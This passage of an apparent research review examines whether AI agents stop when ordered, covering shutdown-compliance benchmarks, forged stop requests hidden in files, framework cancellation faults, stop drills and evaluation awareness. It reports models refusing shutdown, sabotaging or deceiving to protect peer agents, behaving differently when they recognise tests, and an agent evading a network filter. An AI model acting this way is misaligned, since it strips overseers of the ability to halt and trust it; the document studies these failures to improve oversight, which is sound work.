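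The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the runs without a signature counted every reply other than a stop as non-compliance, including the empty and garbled ones that the main runs put in a separate category. Applying the stricter rule to both sets of Terminal-Bench runs gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Non-compliance as published, with signature check | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it |
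|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more often with the signature check, and Fable 5 stopped almost four times as often. DeepSeek stopped much less often, possibly because the longer instructions gave it more ways to get the format wrong.

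The instructions that introduced the check, rather than the signature itself, may have helped the other six models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a check in only 6.9 per cent of its Terminal-Bench tests but stopped in 99.7 per cent. Kimi completed one in 27.2 per cent, yet its failures fell from 29.1 to 5.9 per cent. The instructions also included notice that a trusted operator existed and that stop requests might arrive, along with directions for answering them. This information alone may have made the requests look legitimate. The published results do not include a run with the same instructions but no signature, which would help separate the two effects.

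Checking the signature did not guarantee obedience either. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures. Non-compliance was still less common after confirmation than without it, because models obtained confirmation in 73.6 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. Qwen's non-compliance rate there was 5.4 per cent after a successful check and 12.3 per cent otherwise. The models chose when to check, so this difference does not show that checking made Qwen more obedient.

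Signed instructions have uses beyond shutdown. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing prompts in general so that software can trace each one's source. They report that their defences detected every attack in their evaluation with no false alarms, but they were testing their own design, and Rajagopalan works for a security company.

If the harness can verify that a stop request is genuine, it can also end the run itself. The model's compliance then matters mainly for leaving the work in good order. Munirathinam built a simple version of such a harness, which ends the run when a halt marker appears in a tool result. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, as its design guaranteed, while agents left to decide for themselves stopped in 28 of 120. It never halted on ordinary output in 60 runs. But it checked only for the marker, not for a signature,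 so anyone who could put the marker in a file could presumably stop the agent.

### Stopping for the wrong person

Biyani and colleagues also tested whether agents stop when they should not. They hid a stop request in data that the agent would read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results, and offered no signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro halted on 26 of 32 planted requests and Fable 5 on one. Gemini had one of the best records on genuine requests and Fable 5 one of the worst, so they conclude that agents "trade one failure for the other" when they have no way to check a request's source.

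The trade-off is real for some models, but the comparison mixes different wordings. All the planted requests used the wording about a human overseer and an emergency halt, which was also the one that models obeyed most readily when it was genuine. Keeping to that wording changes the picture:

| Model (Terminal-Bench, no signature check) | Failed to stop on genuine requests, all six wordings | Failed to stop on genuine requests, overseer wording | Halted on planted requests, overseer wording |
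|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

With the same wording, Fable 5 stopped for 96 per cent of the genuine requests and only one of the planted ones. The genuine requests followed the terminal output and the planted ones were inside files or query results, so the model may have used the location to tell them apart. The samples were small, with about 50 genuine requests and 32 planted ones per model. But the results suggest that even without signatures, a model can stop for most genuine requests and few planted ones, at least when the forgery is crude.

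Scoring only obedience would have ranked Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol above Fable 5 without showing how easily a stranger could halt them. Being easy to halt would be a serious weakness in an agent that watches a network for intruders, because an intruder could switch it off by leaving a file for it to read. Scoring only false stops would have put Qwen first, although it ignored nearly half of the genuine requests. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, since an agent that always stops would score the same as one that never stops. The buyer has to decide how many errors of each kind are tolerable.

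Similar trade-offs appear when agents have to decide for themselves whether to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents halt a data analysis when one of its prerequisites has failed, and continue when nothing is wrong. When told that a justified halt would count as finishing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra halted correctly in 79 per cent of cases, up from 23. But it continued correctly in only 67 per cent, down from 82, a drop that measuring only the halts would have missed.

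The main ShutdownMod runs included no forged requests, and every signature check that the controller accepted on the two benchmarks confirmed the request. A model therefore lost nothing by obeying without checking, as GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. It is unknown how often the models would have halted on a forged request when they could check its signature. A fuller test would mix genuine and forged requests with the same wording and placement, so that only the signature distinguished them.

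### What a reply leaves out

ShutdownMod scores what a model writes, and the controller blocks any task command in the reply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and governance of interrupting agents, points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program holding the account sends it. Likewise, a reply that says "stop" does not stop anything until the harness acts on it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such a reply does not establish a lasting shutdown. For example, background processes may keep running, as they can in OpenClaw.

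The test also doesn't measure how much an agent does after the stop order, because it ends after a reply or two. A model that would have stopped after one more command gets the same score as one that would have worked for another hour. Live tests can distinguish these cases. In Munirathinam's, the two OpenAI models ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task.

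*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. ShutdownMod covers only the agent's part in stopping. The mail agent in the first section had to stop within ten seconds, leave nothing running and list its changes. It could pass every ShutdownMod test and still fail to meet all three of these requirements.

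All the tasks are software work, so the results don't show how an agent would respond halfway through a payment or a laboratory procedure. The SWE-chat tests come closest to ordinary use, and outside judges found them harder to recognise as evaluations than the tests from the two benchmarks. But SWE-chat's selection rules excluded conversations that had already been compacted. That is the condition under which Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait, so these tests do not yet cover the best-known failure of this kind. Testers could cover it by including compacted recordings.

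The tests also measure only how a model responds to a stop request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. In every test, the model's only known reason to continue was the task in its recording. Biyani and colleagues note that models that acquired harmful goals in training might resist more, and they propose running the same tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have such goals.

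## Stopping several agents and the work they have passed on

An agent may have queued a message, scheduled an overnight job or handed part of its task to another agent before it receives a stop request. Any of this work can continue after the agent correctly replies that it has stopped.

### Work that outlasts the agent

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent's work can continue after all the operator's usual checks indicate that it has stopped. The agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token (a credential that software presents instead of a password) and sees that the agent's process has exited. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so a program on another machine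 can still pick it up and act on the reservation.

Each of the usual checks leaves something open:

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the cancellation | A service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Delegated tasks, prepared actions, messages in transit |
| The process has exited | One process has ended | Remote tasks, timers, queues, other credentials |
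| The token no longer works | The issuer rejects that token | Credentials derived from it, work already accepted |
| A provider has nothing pending | That provider's own list is clear | A message on its way from another provider |

The last row is the least obvious, because work can still be under way when two providers both correctly report empty queues. One may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and the other may report that its incoming queue is empty just before that message arrives.

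Cancellation also doesn't guarantee that a task will stop. MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to run tools and pass tasks to one another, both rely on the receiving side to cooperate. A tester should therefore count a cancellation sent to a remote agent as another stop request, not as a cut-off.

Zhu and Wang propose stopping in two stages. The operator first retires the authority the agents were working under, so that nobody can use it to issue new permissions. Every service that could still carry out an action then puts up a "fence" that rejects anything relying on the retired authority. In their tests, which used no real providers, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs with cancellation alone and in one run with only the first stage. In the two runs with both stages, the fence rejected it. A fence needs the provider's cooperation. If a provider offers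 no reliable way to query, block or expire its pending work, the verdict is "indeterminate", and waiting longer cannot change it to a pass.

A stop command can also shut down agents that should keep running. If two teams share a helper agent, shutting it down because one team has cancelled its job would ruin the other team's job. *VERA* (2026) proposes that when someone withdraws a delegation, an agent should lose its authority only if no other valid chain of delegation reaches it. Zhu and Wang add that the helper must explicitly switch to the other team's authority, since otherwise it could finish the cancelled job under that team's permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a change of permissions has to interrupt agents in the middle of a long task, and that a check made only at the start would miss the change.

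*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested cancellation in six open-source frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses. They include LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan used small scripted workflows and no model, so the results cover only the cut-off mechanism. In at least one configuration of every framework, the software confirmed a cancellation but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation did not reach. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the same tool in another style, but the person pressing the stop button would have no reason to know how a tool was written. The damage is usually limited to the action already in progress, but that action may be a payment.

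Khan found a more serious fault in the approval step, which pauses an agent until a person says yes or no. Summer Yue had wanted OpenClaw to wait for her approval in this way, but she had only a chat message to enforce it. Five of the six frameworks have an approval step built into their software. In all five, if the agent requested a sensitive action and another action in the same step, the other action went ahead while the sensitive one awaited approval. A person who then rejected the plan was too late to prevent the other action. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see when this occurs. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

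How often this fault appears depends on how the model arranges its work. In tests of real models with unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a benchmark with more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, although text planted by an attacker could trigger it every time.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that must admit each action before it takes effect. It blocked all the measured failures in the six frameworks, but it works only if every action passes through it. Like Zhu and Wang's fence, it puts the block at the point where the action happens, so it does not matter which agent, queue or timer sent the request.

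### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

All of the failures above can occur even when agents cooperate fully. An agent with access to another agent's controls may also interfere with that agent's shutdown. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested this in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published on 23 September 2026. Financial Express reports that they tested 17 models and found interference in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs.

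The first figure is an average over models, and the models in Palisade's tests ranged from never interfering to interfering almost every time, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. The conditions that changed the rate are more useful. Interference became more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. As in Palisade's experiments, an explicit instruction not to interfere reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

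The effect of reversibility has at least two possible explanations. The models may treat other agents as worth protecting, or they may avoid irreversible steps of any kind, which developers want in an agent that can delete files. An experimenter could separate the two by replacing the threatened agent with something else that is hard to restore, such as a database. Meanwhile, operators can suspend an agent and keep its state instead of deleting it. This stops the work just as well and, given these results, should provoke less interference.

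An earlier study had reported similar behaviour under the name "peer preservation". According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at two campuses of the University of California found that leading models would spontaneously deceive people and sabotage systems to keep other models from being switched off. Both studies tested how an agent responds to the shutdown of another, whereas Palisade's robot and arithmetic tests threatened only the model's own work. The September study is the better guide to causes because it included control runs and varied the test conditions.

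A smaller experiment suggests that the presence of another model can also change how a model treats its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* presented four models with decisions about their own shutdown, with or without a peer present, and about the peer's shutdown. Adding a peer to decisions about their own shutdown raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Testing either model alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may behave differently, but increases this large are a good reason to test agents in the groups they will work in.

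It would be rash to infer loyalty from these numbers. The dispute over Palisade's results applies here too, since a model that takes the other agent to be part of its task may protect it for the sake of the task. In the same experiment, the models' behaviour was classified as strategic override, normative refusal or full compliance, and the first two call for different responses. If a model openly refuses to switch off another agent, the operator knows and can try another way, but if it overrides the decision, the operator may believe that the shutdown worked. Financial Express stresses that Knecht and colleagues worked in controlled environments, so their study does not show that a model would defeat a properly designed shutdown mechanism.

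In practice, the finding matters most for the design of the stop mechanism. Fortune reports that many companies are setting up workflows in which one agent manages another and assesses its work. If the managing agent also passes on the order to stop, the operator depends on both agents to comply. A cut-off that a person can operate directly, without going through any agent, removes that dependence.

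### Agents that defer singly but not together

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble stopping groups of agents, even if the agents don't care about each other. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In that model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how good the action is for the person. The person knows, but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one.

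Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person's choices are. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deferring to the person is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. An agent that is very sure of its estimate, or thinks the person's judgement is poor, stops deferring. They call an agent that defers "corrigible".

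Their example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with a kill switch over both. Each agent puts the average value of its own campaign at 0.48 and of the other's at −0.48, with *σ* and *β* equal to 1. The limit is then 0.5, so each agent on its own would wait. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives what agent 1 expects, followed by what agent 2 expects:

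| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Launching here means overriding the kill switch, and waiting means accepting the manager's decision. With agent 2 switched off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true of agent 2 with agent 1 switched off. But if both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expectation from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both have launched, neither gains by changing its choice, and this is the only combination in the table for which that is true. Two agents that would each have waited if the other were off therefore both override the kill switch, and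 each expects less than if both had waited.

The cause is pre-emption. An agent that launches first prevents the manager from running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The exception is when the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. The other campaign then adds the same amount whatever the first agent does, so it does not affect that agent's decision, and the group defers whenever each member does. A small departure from this sum is enough to change the result. With a bonus of 0.15 for running both, an agent whose own campaign has a mean value of 0.4 decides as if the mean were 0.55, which is over the limit.

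Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining values, and they regard it as the norm. Their theorem is only that such cases exist. The agents in the model decide simultaneously, cannot communicate and answer to a single person, and the example depends on differences of one or two hundredths. The result doesn't predict how a group of language models will behave, but it does show that a system can fail a shutdown test even if each of its agents has passed one.

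### A stop drill

The stand-down drill proposed in Homeland Security Newswire has to include agents working as a team. The piece gives as its reason the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another acted together. The failures described so far suggest what such a drill would involve:

1. List everything that could continue the work after the agents stop, including helper agents, background processes, queued messages, timers, credentials and operations at outside providers. Name the person who may order the stop.
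2. Start harmless work that leaves something pending in each of these places. The server check that Munirathinam used is a good core, because it only reads information and always leaves something to do when the order arrives. A tester can add a check delegated to a second agent, a message to a test mailbox timed for ten minutes later and a dummy booking that awaits confirmation.
3. Give one of the helper agents a second job on someone else's authority. This job should survive the stop.
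4. Order the stop midway, in the words and through the channel that an operator would use, and start a clock. In later drills, give the order at other moments, such as while a tool is running or an approval is pending.
5. Leave the agents' access in place for a fixed time and record what they do. Then operate the cut-off.
6. Check the result from outside. Read the logs of the servers, the mailbox and the booking system instead of asking the agents, try every credential, and wait until the longest timer has run out. Mark each item on the list as ended, still active or unknown, and do not count an unknown as a pass.

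The fifth step gives separate evidence about compliance and about the cut-off. If the agents all obey at once, however, the step barely tests the cut-off. The tester can then run a program that has the same access as an agent and ignores every stop request. Such a program is easy to write, and the tester doesn't first have to find a model that disobeys.

Stopping time should be measured from the stop order until the last action takes effect. If every agent acknowledges the order within two seconds but a scheduled message still goes out ten minutes after the order, the stopping time is ten minutes.

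Engineers at process plants have long run tests of this kind. An emergency shut-off valve may stand open for years and seize without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore run regular proof tests, triggering the system and checking that the valve closes, because a signal from the control room shows only that the command was sent. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate *λ*, and every test finds them and leads to a repair, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly *λT*/2, where *T* is the time between tests. A valve that develops an average of one such fault every 50 years would be out of order about 1 per cent of the time with yearly tests, and about 0.5 per cent with tests every six months.

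The formula does not carry over to agents, because their faults come with changes, such as a new model, a new tool or a rewritten prompt, while a valve's build up at a steady rate. A yearly drill would reveal little about a system that its developers alter every week, so a drill should follow each significant change. Regular drills are still worthwhile, because an outside provider may change its service without telling anyone. Plants also run partial tests, in which the valve moves only a little way so that production can continue. These show that the valve isn't stuck but not that it shuts tightly. Similarly, a drill that orders the agents to stop but never operates the real cut-off does not show that the cut-off works.

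Official advice focuses more on being able to stop agents than on proving that the stop works. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its central demand, that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" immediately. The NCSC recognises that this may take more than ending a process, so it recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and cut the connection between the agents and the servers that run the model. It also recommends credentials with the shortest workable lifetime, which limits how long a forgotten one can do harm. Turner's summary includes regular checks of agents' containment but doesn't mention rehearsing a stop.

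Someone must also have the authority to order a stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance tells teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents in *The Law of Stop* and found no usable stop in roughly 80 per cent. Perez argues that in four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal authority, not technology. A drill in which an engineer with full access triggers the stop would not reveal that problem.

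California may go further than the NCSC. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models, with continuing independent verification that the mechanisms work.

### How long it takes to stop

OpenAI says its Control Room system, described in Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*, can cut off any of the research experiments it covers in at most 35 seconds. Every request to a model carries the experiment's identification number. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that experiment may continue. After a stop order, it rejects all of the experiment's requests, whichever model or server they go to. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to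 reduce the delay to zero.

This is a true cut-off, and it fails safely. If Control Room breaks down, OpenAI's research models stop responding until it is working again. But it covers only training and evaluation. OpenAI uses separate mechanisms for ChatGPT and the models it sells to developers, so the 35 seconds do not apply to them. The figure comes from OpenAI, and nobody has published an independent check of it.

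The 35 seconds begin when the stop order reaches Control Room and end with the model's last reply. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must first detect the problem and decide to intervene, and that the research process may keep running afterwards without access to the model. A script that the agent has already started, or a message that it has already queued, needs no further replies from the model, so the operator still has to deal with it after Control Room has stopped the model from making new decisions.

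Two incidents show how long the rest can take. In September 2026, before Control Room, an OpenAI agent in training got round the company's network filter. Clubic reports that staff had an alert within fifteen minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment. A faster switch would have removed much of that delay, but the fifteen minutes alone are about 26 times as long as the 35 seconds. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own evaluations. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

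The drill should therefore include detecting the problem and deciding to stop the agents. A tester can have one of the agents do something harmless but forbidden, without warning the staff on duty, and time everything that follows. This is worth trying at night. OpenAI lets its monitoring model stop some experiments without waiting for a person, which saves time but may cause false stops. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, when more people are watching, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

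No single stopping time suits every system. An agent that sorts mail might lose a few hundred messages if it took 35 seconds to stop. A robot working next to a person must stop much sooner, before a language model could interpret a spoken order. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long language models controlling a robot took to finish responding to an operator's command. With no limit on the text they had to process, the median was 4.4 seconds for GPT-4o mini, 4.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small model on a local computer took 1.26 seconds. A certified protective stop, the kind that factories fit to robots, reacts within milliseconds. The study concludes that fixed monitoring software on the robot itself must handle anything that urgent, leaving the language model only the decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

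## Whether a system that recognises a test behaves as it would in use

A stop test is useful only if the agent treats a real stop request as it treated the one in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption, and it matters more for tests of stopping than for tests of skill. A model that recognises a maths exam still has to solve the problems, so a good score usually shows that it can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an exception, a benchmark of 1,266 problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. But stopping takes almost no skill, so a stop test has to measure whether a model will stop rather than whether it can. A model that stops only when it believes someone is checking would pass every test it recognised, with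 the same score as a model that always stops.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this problem formally. Suppose one model always stops and another stops only when a certain cue is present. If every test contains the cue, the two models produce identical results, and no number of such tests can distinguish them. Any systematic difference between tests and ordinary use, such as tidier prompts, can serve as the cue, even if it does not identify tests perfectly.

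A model's behaviour may depend on the cue incidentally, because the model is fragile. For example, an agent may stop reliably in a toy inbox but not in a full one without having recognised the test. The dependence may also be strategic, with the model using the cue to pursue different aims in the two settings. In both cases, a buyer would see a good score that does not carry over to real work. More realistic tests help with both problems, but a strategic model could exploit any remaining differences.

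### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does, so researchers have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour separately. They can measure recognition by asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or reading its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

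These methods can give sharply conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's figures for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A developer who tracked only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. Such remarks give a lower bound on recognition, and a high rate of them can itself prevent an assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

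Heidari and colleagues also studied six models whose weights anyone can download. In all six, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell benchmark prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no awareness of being tested. Whether the activations for a prompt looked test-like barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

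Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods are not good enough at detecting from a model's activations alone whether it has recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign let them identify the conversations in which the model had recognised a test. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the activations.

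In a set of agentic-misalignment scenarios, the model printed the sign in only 0.4 per cent of runs, even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents, but it does mean that a tester cannot yet settle the matter by looking inside the model.

Researchers measure the effect on behaviour by changing what the model has reason to believe and comparing the results. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, describes adding a notice to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The notice greatly reduced the measured bias for almost all the models that received it. This is clear evidence that behaviour can change when a model is told it is being tested, but a notice is much blunter than the cues a model might pick up for itself, and a model may take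 it as a hint to be careful.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied cases in which a model suspects a test without being told of one. They gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, chosen because they prompted the most talk of testing, and ran each one 500 times. The model refused in 34.7 per cent of runs in which its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6 per cent of those in which it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8 per cent of those in which it thought the user was testing its safety. This is only a correlation, because a more alarming request could prompt both the mention of a test and the refusal.

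They therefore took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about testing, and let the model continue. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between two such remarks, one about following complex instructions and the other about the ability to refuse. So the remark affected behaviour, but the paper contradicts itself about which one made the model more compliant.

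Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. Heidari and colleagues report in their review that Schoen and colleagues (2025) found models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. Some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that remarks about testing made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that such remarks had only a limited effect on open-weight reasoning models.

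Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. So even if a model's reasoning never mentions a test, testers cannot conclude that its score was unaffected by recognising one.

None of these experiments involved a stop request, and recognising a test could make a model either more or less likely to obey one. A model that suspects a test might obey in order to look good. It might also take the stop request for part of a puzzle, as Gemini often seemed to do in DeepMind's version of the arithmetic test, and the test would then understate its obedience. A tester could easily investigate this with recorded work, by replaying the same recording and stop request in two versions, one with details that suggest a test and one with details that suggest real use, and comparing the non-compliance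 rates.

### How obvious a stop test is to an outside judge

Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. LURE, a method that Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, does this by replaying realistic agent interactions and adding the test prompt at the end. It measures how recognisable the tests are by having other AI models read each transcript and judge whether it came from a test.

Biyani and colleagues adapted this measure for ShutdownMod. Their judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each judge answered five differently worded versions of the question whether a transcript was an evaluation or a real interaction, giving a probability from 0 to 1, and the score is the average. The judges scored each recording as it stood before the stop request, and again with the request and the model's reply:

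| Source of the recording | Before the stop request | With the stop exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (developers' sessions) | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The benchmark tasks were obviously tests from the start, so the stop exchange added little further evidence that they were. The developers' sessions looked much more like real work until the stop request arrived.

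On a separate set of labelled transcripts, the same judges gave real conversations an average score of 0.807 and evaluations an average of 0.966. By that standard, the SWE-chat tests, at 0.788, look no more artificial than ordinary use. But the reference set may be a poor match for coding work, since the developers' sessions scored only 0.430 before the stop request. The rise of 0.358 is therefore more informative than the final score, and it shows that the stop exchange was a strong clue that the session was a test. The final score of 0.788 also does not mean that the judges were right 79 per cent of the time.

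One reason is probably that people seldom order an agent to stop everything, and when they do, they rarely write as ShutdownMod does. Each of its requests ends with a note saying that it is a signed directive the agent can verify. On SWE-chat, the wording about a live system being down, which includes an incident number, had the highest average, at 0.892. The scheduler's wording had the lowest, at 0.700, although the transcripts also differed in other ways.

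Requests late in a session looked less like tests to the judges than early ones in the same session, by 0.109 on average, perhaps because the judges had read more real work by then. A tester could use this by placing more requests late, but not all of them, since some models fail mostly near the beginning.

A stop request reveals a test only if it differs from the requests the model receives in use. Operators could make deployment more like the test by using the same signed requests and holding regular drills during live work. A model that obeyed only in tests could not then tell from the request alone that an emergency was real, though it might tell from other evidence, such as the state of the system it was working on.

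The judges' scores are only a proxy for what the tested model recognises. The judge is usually a different model, which reads the reply as well as the request and has been asked to look for signs of a test. The tested model is in the middle of a task and has not been asked to look. It may notice less than the judge, or more, for example if it saw the benchmark in training. The judges differed from each other by 0.107 on average for the SWE-chat sessions. Biyani and colleagues accept that the scores do not establish what the agent knew. A high score is a good reason to distrust a pass, but the model may have recognised the test even when the score is low.

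### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by building the test from real conversations and checking after release whether it predicted what happened. OpenAI announced such a method on 16 June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

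The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model in use and cut each one off after a message from the user. The candidate, an unreleased OpenAI model, writes the next reply. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds, and the researchers use each count to forecast how often that behaviour will occur in use. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results.

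The simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4 per cent of the real conversations and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the traditional evaluations. It seems to have recognised most of the traditional evaluations by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

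The forecasts had mixed success. OpenAI emphasises the result for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92 per cent of these cases, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that had caused problems before.

These percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the older method, across three releases. Three of the older method's six misses were in the extremism category, where it never recorded a failure by any model and so could not predict a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16. The simulation is probably better, but by less than the percentages suggest.

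Williams and colleagues had also registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming they would match the previous model's. The data did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. One reason is that many of the rates hardly changed, which makes "no change" hard to beat. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer does not know before release which those will be.

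The second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict the rates themselves more accurately than the older method, was supported (*p* = 0.047). But this result depends on corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes, and the team says it should not count as confirmation. The team had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before it had looked at the real rates. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, and the audit found none.

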